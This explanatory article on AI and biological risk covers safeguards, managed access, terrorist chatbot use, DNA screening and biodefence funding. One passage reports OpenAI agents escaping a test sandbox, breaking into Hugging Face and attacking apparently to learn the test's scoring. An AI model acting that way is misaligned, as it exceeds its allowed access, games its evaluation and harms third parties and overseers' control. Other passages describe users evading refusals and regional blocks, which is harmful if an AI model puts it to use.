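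Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. For open models, the removal has to survive further training by anyone who downloads the files. The Texas team proposed "weight-locking", which alters a model so that its most sensitive parts resist such training. If it works, it would address the main weakness of data filtering, but it is a new proposal for a specialised kind of model. Filtering also can't stop a user from giving a capable model the missing information, or an AI agent from looking it up online.

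A different remedy is to avoid releasing the riskiest tools in full. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative plan published in the week of the town hall, sorts tools into four levels of risk. The checks on users depend on the level and on whether they want to download the tool or use it on a server controlled by the developer or another host.

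| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on a controlled server |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to need it |

For a low-risk download, the developer might ask for only an email address and an affiliation. For a high-risk one, the developer might examine grant documents or call a colleague of the applicant. Hosting the model on a server also helps honest users, because many biologists lack the computing power and programming skill to run a large model themselves. Google DeepMind already does something like this with AlphaFold 3, which anyone can use online but only noncommercial users can download.

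Managed access is a sensible way to protect biological design tools that haven't been released yet, but it can't do much about existing ones, most of which are already open-source. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that once a developer has released a model in full, some version of it will probably always be available. University laboratories may also struggle to keep up the checks, since their staff change often and they have little money for such work.

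### The case for blocking, and its costs

People who favour strong safeguards can accept nearly all of this and still object to giving up on blocking. A delay of four to seven months is valuable if governments and scientists use it, and each new closed model brings another delay because it starts with a lead over the open ones. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey thought a package of safeguards would remove most of the extra risk they expected from AI, although that package included keeping the best models closed.

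Blocking also works best against novices, who are least able to get around it. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that anyone can download, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Even at half a byte each, these would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A novice would probably have to pay a company to run the model, and that company could keep records, apply filters and close accounts. This protection depends on the company choosing to take those steps, and it will weaken as smaller models improve.

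These obstacles are minor for a trained team with money. The case for blocking is therefore stronger as a defense against impulsive or unskilled attackers than against the experts who could do the most harm.

The burden of these safeguards falls mainly on legitimate researchers. Research that protects people from disease is among the hardest for filters to distinguish from weapons research. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. A filter that slows vaccine research also delays part of the resilience that Altman wants. OpenAI's testers reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT Agent was needlessly cautious, and the company said it had deliberately accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests. OpenAI also concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

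Trusted access reduces this burden for the scientists who get it. OpenAI limited its special access programme to selected institutions that already had service agreements with it. Carter and Butchello found that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and several of the experts they interviewed wanted more flexible criteria. Governments can also override a company's decision about whom to trust. In 2026 US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations only after the government approved. *Five Things* raises the concern that such restrictions would push users abroad towards Chinese models, which American safeguards would not cover.

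## What real attacks and the events of 2026 show

Terrorists have hardly ever used biological agents, which account for about 0.02 percent of all recorded terrorist attacks, according to a medical journal study cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. *Going Viral*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, puts the number of terrorist events at more than 200,000. At that rate, 200,000 events would include about 40 biological attacks.

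The deadliest biological attack in modern US history was the series of anthrax letters posted in 2001, which killed five people. Investigators blamed a microbiologist from the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that another 22 people were infected, while *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives 17 infections with five deaths. Both figures probably come from the same total of 22 people infected, of whom five died and 17 survived.

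Counts of attacks vary more, because researchers disagree about what to include. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a review that found 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and 24 "biocrimes", such as poisonings for private reasons, between 1990 and 2015. Many of the incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. All 66 together killed six people, five in the anthrax letters and one in a biocrime. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, which covers attacks by violent groups, uses a wider definition and counts 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020, or about four a year. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, presumably because she left out hoaxes and failed plots.

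Even well-equipped groups have fallen short of their plans. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, members with scientific training and years to prepare before it released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50. Transformer reports that the cult's original plan could have killed hundreds, possibly thousands. Aum had also tried to use biological weapons, but those attempts killed nobody.

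### Why there have been so few

One explanation is that people who wanted to attack did not know enough biology. Altman endorsed this view in June 2026, when he and other AI leaders signed an open letter warning that AI may erode "the knowledge barriers which have historically prevented bad actors from obtaining biological weapons". START's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025), from a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, gives the explanation some support. It concludes that violent groups generally lack biological skills, and that sophisticated attempts are extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. If lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, a chatbot that explains biology to anyone could greatly increase the risk of an attack.

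The other explanation is that hardly anyone who could carry out a biological attack wants to. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer was that most people are busy and have no wish to commit it. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, or roughly a quarter of a million since the anthrax letters, and nobody in the country has carried out a deadlier biological attack in that time. On this view, AI matters less because it supplies expertise that many harmless people already have.

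AI could still matter even if very few people want to commit mass murder. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could, and 250,000 people have the skill. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.25. If AI gave the same skill to 25 million people, the expected number would rise to 25 without any change in motive. AI would matter little only if most of those 25 failed for some other reason, such as poor organisation, lack of equipment or getting caught.

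Aum looks like good evidence for that. The cult had the motive and a good deal of knowledge, and it still failed to achieve its aim. But Manheim's explanation is that it never worked out how to carry out the release effectively, and Transformer's reporter suggests that a modern AI model might have helped with that kind of planning. Aum's failure can therefore count as one of organisation or of knowledge, depending on whether good operational advice counts as knowledge.

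With so few cases, nobody can separate these explanations statistically. Batalis contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed attacks. Most people who never attempted a biological attack lacked the motive, the skill and the equipment, so their inaction does not show which of these mattered most. The records also miss plots that people abandoned before anyone noticed, and START thinks that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do. Sometimes it is unclear whether an attack worked. In 1763 a British commander, Jeffery Amherst, plotted to spread smallpox among Native Americans. About a hundred people died of smallpox in the Ohio Country that year, but nobody knows how many caught it because of his plan rather than from existing outbreaks.

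### Suspects who may have used AI

No publicly documented case up to early December 2026 appears to show that someone was planning a biological attack, used an AI model to help, and got further with it than they would have with a search engine. Such a case would be more informative than the old record.

The closest is a ricin case in India. Ricin is a plant poison that cannot spread from person to person, so even a successful attack could not start a pandemic. In November 2025 the Gujarat Anti-Terrorism Squad arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men, and accused them of working for a branch of Islamic State. A police source quoted in ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) said that the doctor had not finished making the poison and that investigators did not know how the men meant to use it.

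By May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency had charged the three men with conspiring to poison large numbers of people in public places, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026). DeshGujarat's *NIA Chargesheets Three in ISIS-Linked Bioterror Conspiracy Busted by Gujarat ATS* (2026) reports that the agency also says the doctor turned his home into a secret laboratory and a foreign handler promised to make him Islamic State's leader in South Asia. A court has yet to test the prosecutors' claims.

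Neither report of the charges mentions AI. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) says the doctor used a chatbot, citing an assessment by a private company, Indago Technologies, but no police or court document. According to the assessment, he looked up chemicals and suppliers using ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot. Alexe calls this an early example of a plotter seeking knowledge through AI, which is fair if the company is right, but it would not show that the chatbot helped. The doctor also had search engines, a medical degree and a foreign handler, and investigators concluded that he had not isolated any ricin.

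People were also trying to use ricin long before chatbots existed. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. In the autumn of 2026, a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a 34-year-old man for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). Neither of the two charges against him concerns AI. As chatbots become part of daily life, more suspects in such cases will turn out to have used one, whether or not it made any difference.

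The evidence of AI use is firmer in some non-biological attacks. In 2025 a bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed one person, and federal authorities said that records from an AI chat application showed two suspects using it to help plan the attack, according to reports collected by the AI Incident Database. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's part in a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). The company was in effect denying uplift. Whether or not it is right about that case, a prosecutor in a biological case would have to answer the same argument, and chat records alone would not refute it.

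### What Anthropic found among its own users

AI companies can see attempts that never reach a court. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm, including biological, and describes misuse that the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that five of the cases were biological, on subjects that included bird flu, the family of viruses that causes smallpox, and toxins from venom. The users got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. In 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts that it considered potentially concerning.

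All the people in the five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic admits that it could not tell whether they meant harm. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* describes one who wanted help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that might lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. A terrorist would be unlikely to describe a plot to a funding body, although a government weapons programme might well use civilian research as cover. A scientist in an excluded country would have to hide from Anthropic to use Claude, so hiding does not prove bad intentions either.

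These 35 cases involve suspicious research, and it would be wrong to call them bioweapons plots. They suggest that the hard cases for a filter come from trained people, the group that many biosecurity experts worry about most. They give little evidence of how much AI helped. Anthropic says that its older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It no longer gives that assurance about its current models, but it found none of the biological misuse on Fable or Mythos, its most capable ones. It cannot see what people do with other developers' models.

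In an article about bioweapons, McPhillips quotes Anthropic as saying that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In the report, that sentence is the heading of a passage about hacking, and Anthropic did not make the same claim about biology.

### Boko Haram's chatbots

The best evidence on how an active terrorist organisation uses AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. Her findings, summarised in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, contradict the common view that jihadists adopt AI slowly and use it mostly for propaganda. Former members said that both main factions had set up specialist AI units, which asked chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek questions and passed the answers to commanders. Foreign trainers linked to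 Islamic State had taught some of them to use the tools. The factions asked about explosives, captured weapons and tactics, and used AI to review their attacks afterwards.

Biology hardly featured. Some former members were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons, and some said the group had considered them. But Juelich writes that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", as quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. She sees the findings as a warning that terrorists might seek help from AI with chemical and biological weapons in future. According to *Five Things*, she thinks Boko Haram does not rule such weapons out but is probably not pursuing them.

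The study doesn't measure how much AI helped, and Juelich doesn't claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. Former members described bigger explosions and better use of small units, but they had no way to know what the group would have achieved without AI. Their enthusiasm is also not a reliable guide to the quality of the advice. *Five Things* quotes a former member's account of fighters who saw motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and asked AI how to do it. Eighteen men died practising and eight learned the jump, which the former member seems to have regarded as a success.

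The findings support Altman's doubts about blocking, because trained users got past refusals and switched to another account or another company's model when they had to. Most of this evidence concerns older safeguards, and Juelich did not test whether the same tactics work against the latest ones. The findings on biology are more reassuring. A violent organisation with money for subscriptions, staff who did little but question chatbots, and some interest in killing on a large scale used AI to get better at the kind of fighting it already did. That fits the view that motive and organisation matter at least as much as knowledge. This is only one organisation, though, and an insurgent army that wants to hold territory has less use for an epidemic than a small cult might.

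### How Altman's bet turned out

Altman's bet on biology applied only if something went visibly and seriously wrong with AI in 2026. For example, someone in January might have pictured 1,000 possible versions of the year, with nothing terrible happening in 950 and an AI disaster in the other 50. If the disaster was biological in 20 of those, a matter of hacking in 15 and something else in 15, biology would be the best single guess about the form an unlikely disaster would take. But we couldn't tell from a quiet year whether the guess was good, because 950 of the years would be quiet however the other 50 were divided.

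In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were probably at large for days, according to *Five Things*, and left hints that would help later models do the same. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

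The incident was certainly visible. Nine days after the breakout, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Whether the incident was "really wrong" in Altman's sense is a matter of opinion. It caused no reported deaths, and the known harm was mostly financial. Hugging Face's chief executive reportedly asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help pay for the defences his company now needed. But the models had escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, which AI safety researchers had feared for years. *Five Things* described it as the one story of the week that deserved everyone's attention.

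If the Hugging Face intrusion counts as something going visibly wrong, Altman lost his bet, because the intrusion was not biological. If it was too small to count, the bet is void because its condition was never met. He could still win only if a biological disaster happens in the last weeks of December. He also seems to have had human attackers in mind, but no criminal misused a model at Hugging Face, so vetting customers or filtering their questions would not have prevented the intrusion.

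Anthropic's threat report allows an unusually clean comparison between biology and cybersecurity, because the company was watching the same models over the same months. The biology cases it describes are research requests that may have been innocent, while the cybersecurity cases had real victims. One group, whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian espionage, used Claude in operations aimed at more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to a collective called ShinyHunters got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

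That is what most forecasters would have expected, since they thought hacking was a more likely cause of an AI disaster than deliberate weapons use. Altman's guess may still have been reasonable, because a single event is evidence of which forecast was better, but not proof. Suppose that in January one person gave biology a 40 percent share of possible disasters and hacking 30 percent, while another gave biology 10 percent and hacking 60 percent. If a single disaster then happened and it involved hacking, the second person would have given that outcome twice the probability that the first did. A listener who had trusted them equally should then be about 67 percent confident that the second had the better picture.

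A year without a biological attack is much weaker evidence about the danger itself. The review cited above found one deadly bioterrorist incident in the 43 years from 1972 to 2014. If that is the normal rate, about 98 percent of years will pass without one. If AI had tripled the rate, about 93 percent still would. So someone who in January saw a 50 percent chance that AI had tripled the risk should have lowered that figure only to about 49 percent after a year without an attack. Lowering it to 25 percent would take about 24 such years in a row, and the models will have changed greatly long before then.

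If police recovered an attacker's conversations with a chatbot and found that it had solved a problem the attacker had been stuck on for months, that single case would be better evidence that lack of knowledge was the barrier than anything in the record so far. The conversations might also show that the chatbot was useless, or that the attacker was a trained virologist who barely needed it.

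## How ready society's defences are

Altman advised relying less on AI companies to prevent every misuse and building a society that can cope with an attack. At the town hall, he supported this with a comparison to fire. The comparison can't show that the defences exist, but it is worth testing because the man Altman borrowed it from now decides how OpenAI's charitable arm spends its money on biosecurity.

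### The comparison with fire

Wojciech Zaremba became head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in March 2026. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he expands Altman's comparison with fire safety, adding hydrants and professional fire departments to the fire codes and flame-resistant materials that Altman mentioned. He also uses the example of electricity. After Thomas Edison's power station opened in Manhattan in 1882, workers and passers-by were electrocuted, and cities debated giving electricity up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing laboratories and a national code eventually made it safe enough for a child to flip a switch.

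The comparison with fire works well in some respects. Fires and epidemics both start small and grow by spreading to whatever is nearby, so time saved at the beginning matters far more than time saved later. Disease surveillance works like a smoke alarm. Clean indoor air is more like a brick wall, since it protects people before anyone notices a problem, whoever or whatever caused it.

The comparison with fire is less apt for contagious diseases. A house fire is visible and usually stays in one place, but an infected person can board a plane before feeling ill, so an outbreak may have reached several countries by the time a doctor in one of them becomes suspicious. Water also works on almost any house fire, whereas a new pathogen may require a drug that nobody has invented.

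Intent also matters. Most fires are accidents, but someone planning an attack can study the defences and look for gaps. Arson is a closer parallel, and societies have never relied on fire codes alone to deal with it. They also prosecute arsonists and control who can buy explosives, which is a kind of blocking.

Zaremba acknowledges that speed is a third difference. He says resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, but AI allows only years. This weakens the argument more than he admits. Builders learned from repeated city fires over those millennia, and nobody wants to learn about engineered pandemics through repeated outbreaks. Although people eventually coped with fire, Altman's advice requires them to build resilience before freely available models become dangerous.

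The most important feature of fire codes is that they are compulsory. After the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament required Londoners to rebuild in brick or stone rather than cheap timber. Modern codes also bind builders, and an inspector can refuse to let anyone move into a building. If AI is like fire, the companies that build it should expect binding rules and inspections as well as better public defences. Altman mentioned fire codes at the town hall, but only to make a point about society's defences.

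### Early detection and diagnosis

The oldest American alarm for a biological attack is BioWatch, a network of air samplers that the government set up in major cities after the anthrax letters. Technicians collect the filters every day and test them for a list of known agents, a process that can take up to 36 hours. According to the Department of Homeland Security, the system has reported 149 detections in more than 7 million tests. All were of organisms that occur naturally in the environment, and none was from an attack. Because real attacks are so rare, this record can't show whether BioWatch would detect one, but it has given officials a lot of practice at recognizing harmless alarms.

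Sewage monitoring has been more useful. Infected people shed a pathogen's genetic material whether or not they see a doctor, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has monitored wastewater since 2020, now at several hundred sites. Rising levels of a virus can show up days before clinics notice more patients. Like BioWatch, though, the programme mostly tests for pathogens its scientists chose in advance.

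Tests for known pathogens could miss an engineered one. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample and using software to sort it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also writes virology tests for AI models, runs the main American pilot with its partners. By November 2025 the pilot was sampling at 31 sites in 19 cities and had detected measles in Hawaii and West Nile virus in Missouri. Both are familiar, natural viruses, so detecting them is evidence that the method works, but not that it would recognise something new.

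The pilot is also slow. SecureBio reports that it takes 14 days to turn a sample into a result officials could act on. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave it $17.2 million to cut that to three days within a year, process more material and collect nasal swabs in three more cities. The target is believable because most of the improvement should come from faster transport and laboratory automation, with little new research.

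Eleven days matter a great deal in a growing outbreak. If the number of cases doubles every four days (an invented but realistic rate), then over 11 days it grows by a factor of

2^(11/4) ≈ 6.7

so a health department that got its warning on the third day would face about a seventh as many cases as one that got it on the fourteenth. This assumes that the samplers pick up the pathogen at the same point in both cases. SecureBio does not claim that the grant will protect the country. It says that a system large enough to do so would need "significantly more money and effort".

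Detecting a threat helps only if somebody responds, and the United States has no agreed plan under which a worrying signal automatically releases money or starts work on a vaccine. The country was slow to detect and respond to bird flu in dairy cows, even though the outbreak was natural and nobody was trying to hide it. The virus spread for about four months before laboratories confirmed it in March 2024, and by then it had reached farms in eight states. Weeks then passed before the federal government required farmers to test cows before moving them between states.

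Diagnostic tests come next, because doctors need to know which patients have the disease. Once scientists have a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design a laboratory test within days, but producing and distributing a reliable one is harder. The CDC's first COVID-19 kits were faulty, and for several weeks in February 2020 most American laboratories could not test for the virus. AI might help scientists design a test faster, but that alone would not prevent delays in producing and distributing it.

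### Vaccines and drugs

The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days to be authorised, faster than any vaccine before it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to cut that to 100 days for pathogens related to those scientists already understand. For a completely unfamiliar pathogen, it thinks 200 or 300 days is more realistic.

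AI alone is unlikely to meet these targets. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, helped by two decades of research on related viruses, so even instant design would have saved only a few of the 326 days. The rest went on trials, manufacturing and regulatory review, which depend on volunteers, factories and officials. AI could save much more time with an unfamiliar pathogen, where choosing what the vaccine should target might take months, but current models are not good at this.

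Antibodies look more promising. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported that an AI model had designed new antibodies that attached to chosen targets. An antibody can attach to a virus without disabling it, but a laboratory can quickly test many candidates to find ones that disable it. Moderna has shown in a small human trial that an injection of mRNA, the genetic material in its COVID-19 vaccine, can make the body produce an antibody directly. Nobody has yet combined these steps into a working response to an outbreak.

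Even if CEPI met its 100-day target, an outbreak that doubled every four days would double 25 times before a vaccine was ready, growing about 33-million-fold. No real epidemic grows that steadily, because people change their behaviour and the virus runs out of people to infect. Still, vaccines would take too long to be the first line of defence against a fast-spreading disease, so other measures have to slow it while scientists work.

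Governments can also stockpile medicines, but they tend to prepare for a repeat of the last attack. After the anthrax letters, America spent nearly half of its national medical stockpile budget on anthrax vaccine for about a decade. The vaccine protects against only one disease, which doesn't spread between people. Political support for newer technology is unreliable. In 2025 the US health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines for respiratory viruses, although mRNA technology had produced the fastest-developed vaccine in history.

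### Protective equipment and clean air

Masks and clean air can slow the spread of an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. A well-fitting respirator filters out most infectious particles, while ventilation and filters lower the amount of virus in a room. Two newer methods aim to disable germs while people are present. One is far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that damages microbes but appears to be much safer for skin and eyes than ordinary germicidal lamps. The other is a fine vapour of glycol, a chemical used in stage fog.

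Even far from perfect protection could have a large benefit. Suppose that each infected person passes a disease to 1.8 others, and that masks and cleaner air prevent half of those infections. Each person then infects only 0.9 others, so the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would include about 35 people, compared with about 35,700 without the protection. These figures are also invented, and masks and cleaner air would not affect a pathogen that spreads through food or insects, but the example shows why many biosecurity specialists favour these methods.

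Far-UVC light kills microbes in laboratory air, but it is much harder to show that a lamp in an office prevents disease, because staff also catch infections at home and on the bus. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is looking for projects that could cut the amount of pathogen people inhale "by orders of magnitude". It also wants to strengthen the evidence for such methods and pay for tools to verify that they work. It has supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiles of respirators for essential workers. It has also supported Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops far-UVC and glycol vapours, neither of which is common in ordinary buildings.

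Part of the reason is that building owners have to pay for cleaner air, while the benefits go to everyone who enters and everyone they meet afterwards. Sprinklers posed the same problem, and building codes solved it by requiring owners to install them. This is probably the most useful lesson from the fire comparison, though a government would need better evidence of benefit to justify a similar rule for air.

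### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Altman said that AI was part of the solution as well as the problem. His colleague Joshua Achiam made the fullest case for this on OpenAI's April panel (*Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI*, 2026). He said AI could help defenders find and fix weaknesses on a scale they could not previously afford, until an attack becomes so expensive that few people bother. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), builds a framework on the related idea that good defences discourage attacks as well as limit the damage. Such defences might well deter a government, but probably not a cult that expected the world to end.

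Defenders also far outnumber attackers, can work openly in proper laboratories, and get the best models through trusted access months before attackers can download anything comparable.

An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while defenders must cover many. Cybersecurity is a poor guide to biodefence because no one can update millions of immune systems overnight, the way a software company can repair millions of computers. OpenAI concedes the general point in its own biodefence plan, which states that "biology is physical" and that useful progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, public health work and trust.

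The physical side of biology slows attackers too. In the Active Site trial, about 95 percent of the beginners with AI failed to finish the core tasks. But an attacker with a contagious agent might need to succeed only once, in one room, while defenders might then need hundreds of millions of doses and the cooperation of the people who have to take them. Better advice from a chatbot does little to help defenders produce those doses or persuade people to take them.

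Nobody has measured whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. On present evidence, it seems likely to favour defenders who already have sensors, stockpiles and factories, because it can make all of these more efficient. Where they don't exist, attackers may benefit first, because AI helps most easily with planning and information. If so, the balance depends more on how much governments build in advance than on the AI models themselves.

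### Screening DNA orders

One defence, DNA synthesis screening, does not fit neatly under either of Altman's headings. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it from a sequence the customer supplies. In screening, the seller compares that sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff can ask what the order is for, refuse it or report it. Screening is a form of prevention, but it happens when someone orders the DNA, so it can stop a person who got help from an open-weight model that no AI company controls.

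For years, American sellers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI called for a national screening framework, which the White House published in 2024. It required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office, and in May 2025 he issued a new order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed that deadline by 15 months, so the rules were still unsettled when Altman spoke at the town hall.

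On 29 January 2026, three days after the event, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to make screening compulsory across the industry, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Democrat Amy Klobuchar co-sponsored it. Trump's own order had asked for legislation, according to a briefing by the advocacy group ARI (2026). A milder House proposal would use voluntary standards to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation", according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

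In June, Altman, Amodei and other AI leaders signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA and RNA sellers screen their orders and keep records that could help investigators trace an attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. Some of the companies that would have to comply, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. They have a commercial reason to support the letter, because a firm that screens carefully has higher costs than a rival that doesn't.

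The White House finally issued its replacement policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework had relied largely on companies to vouch for themselves.

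The new policy is stricter than the previous one but applies to far fewer people than the Cotton-Klobuchar bill would. Information on the bill's penalties comes from PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

| | White House policy of November 2026 | Cotton-Klobuchar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federally funded buyers and the suppliers they use | All companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines |
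| Penalties | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion from federal money | Fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations |
| Timing | Full force in October 2027 | Rules due within a year of the bill becoming law |
| Who can undo it | A future administration | Congress |

In December 2026 the bill had still not passed. Neither had a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists as introduced on 31 August and sent to committee. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress. (NTI has an interest in the subject, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI gave it a grant for an international system to share warnings about biosecurity threats from AI.)

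Specialists interviewed by the journal *Science* welcomed the November policy but had reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but he found some of the wording vague and wanted suppliers to screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States, and that scientists can alter dangerous organisms without ordering new DNA. She regarded screening as one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

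American rules could still have some effect abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

A deeper objection is that synthesis will become decentralised. Benchtop machines already let laboratories print their own short pieces of DNA, and if the machines improve enough, fewer people will need to order from a company. The November policy tries to address this by requiring new machines to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. It does not cover the many machines already in use, according to 王, and only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins. Predictions that these machines would soon make much longer pieces have been wrong for over a decade,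 so the problem may develop slowly, but a sudden improvement is possible.

Some of the strongest supporters of screening share this worry. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit funder, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both targets were just met, and the second applied only to firms that screened, about 72 percent of suppliers would screen well (0.80 × 0.90). Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) concede in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new laboratory techniques have made today's screening insufficient by itself, and that AI agents may have made many current procedures inadequate without further work. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They remain optimistic about fixing these problems, but are prepared to give screening a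 lower priority if it stops being robust.

Screening is worth having because it is cheap compared with a vaccine programme, the industry largely supports it, and it adds an obstacle for the people most likely to make mistakes. But like the filters on AI models, it will need constant fixes, and it can lose its value as the technology spreads.

### What OpenAI has paid for

In October 2025, before Altman's speech, OpenAI joined two venture capital firms in backing Valthos, a New York company developing software to detect and counter biological attacks. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Backs a New Venture Trying to Thwart AI Bio-Attacks* puts the total investment at $30 million and the staff at nine. The summary does not give OpenAI's share. As an investor, OpenAI will profit if Valthos succeeds.

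The OpenAI Foundation had already promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. In March 2026, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, partly towards that commitment. The $1 billion covers four programmes: life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community projects. Headlines sometimes linked the sum to biological risks, but biosecurity is only one part of the resilience programme, alongside the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba later added cybersecurity to the list and wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but he did not say how much of that would go to biosecurity.

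The $17.2 million for SecureBio is less than 2 percent of the $1 billion. It also has the most clearly measurable goal, since anyone can check in a year whether the delay has fallen from 14 days to three. The foundation is new to giving on this scale. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit company.

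The SecureBio grant is awkward because another part of SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological dangers. SecureBio says that the two teams have separate leaders and budgets, and that the grant doesn't limit what it can publish. Those are sensible protections against direct pressure, but they can't entirely remove the temptation to soften findings to please a donor, especially one whose endowment consists largely of OpenAI shares.

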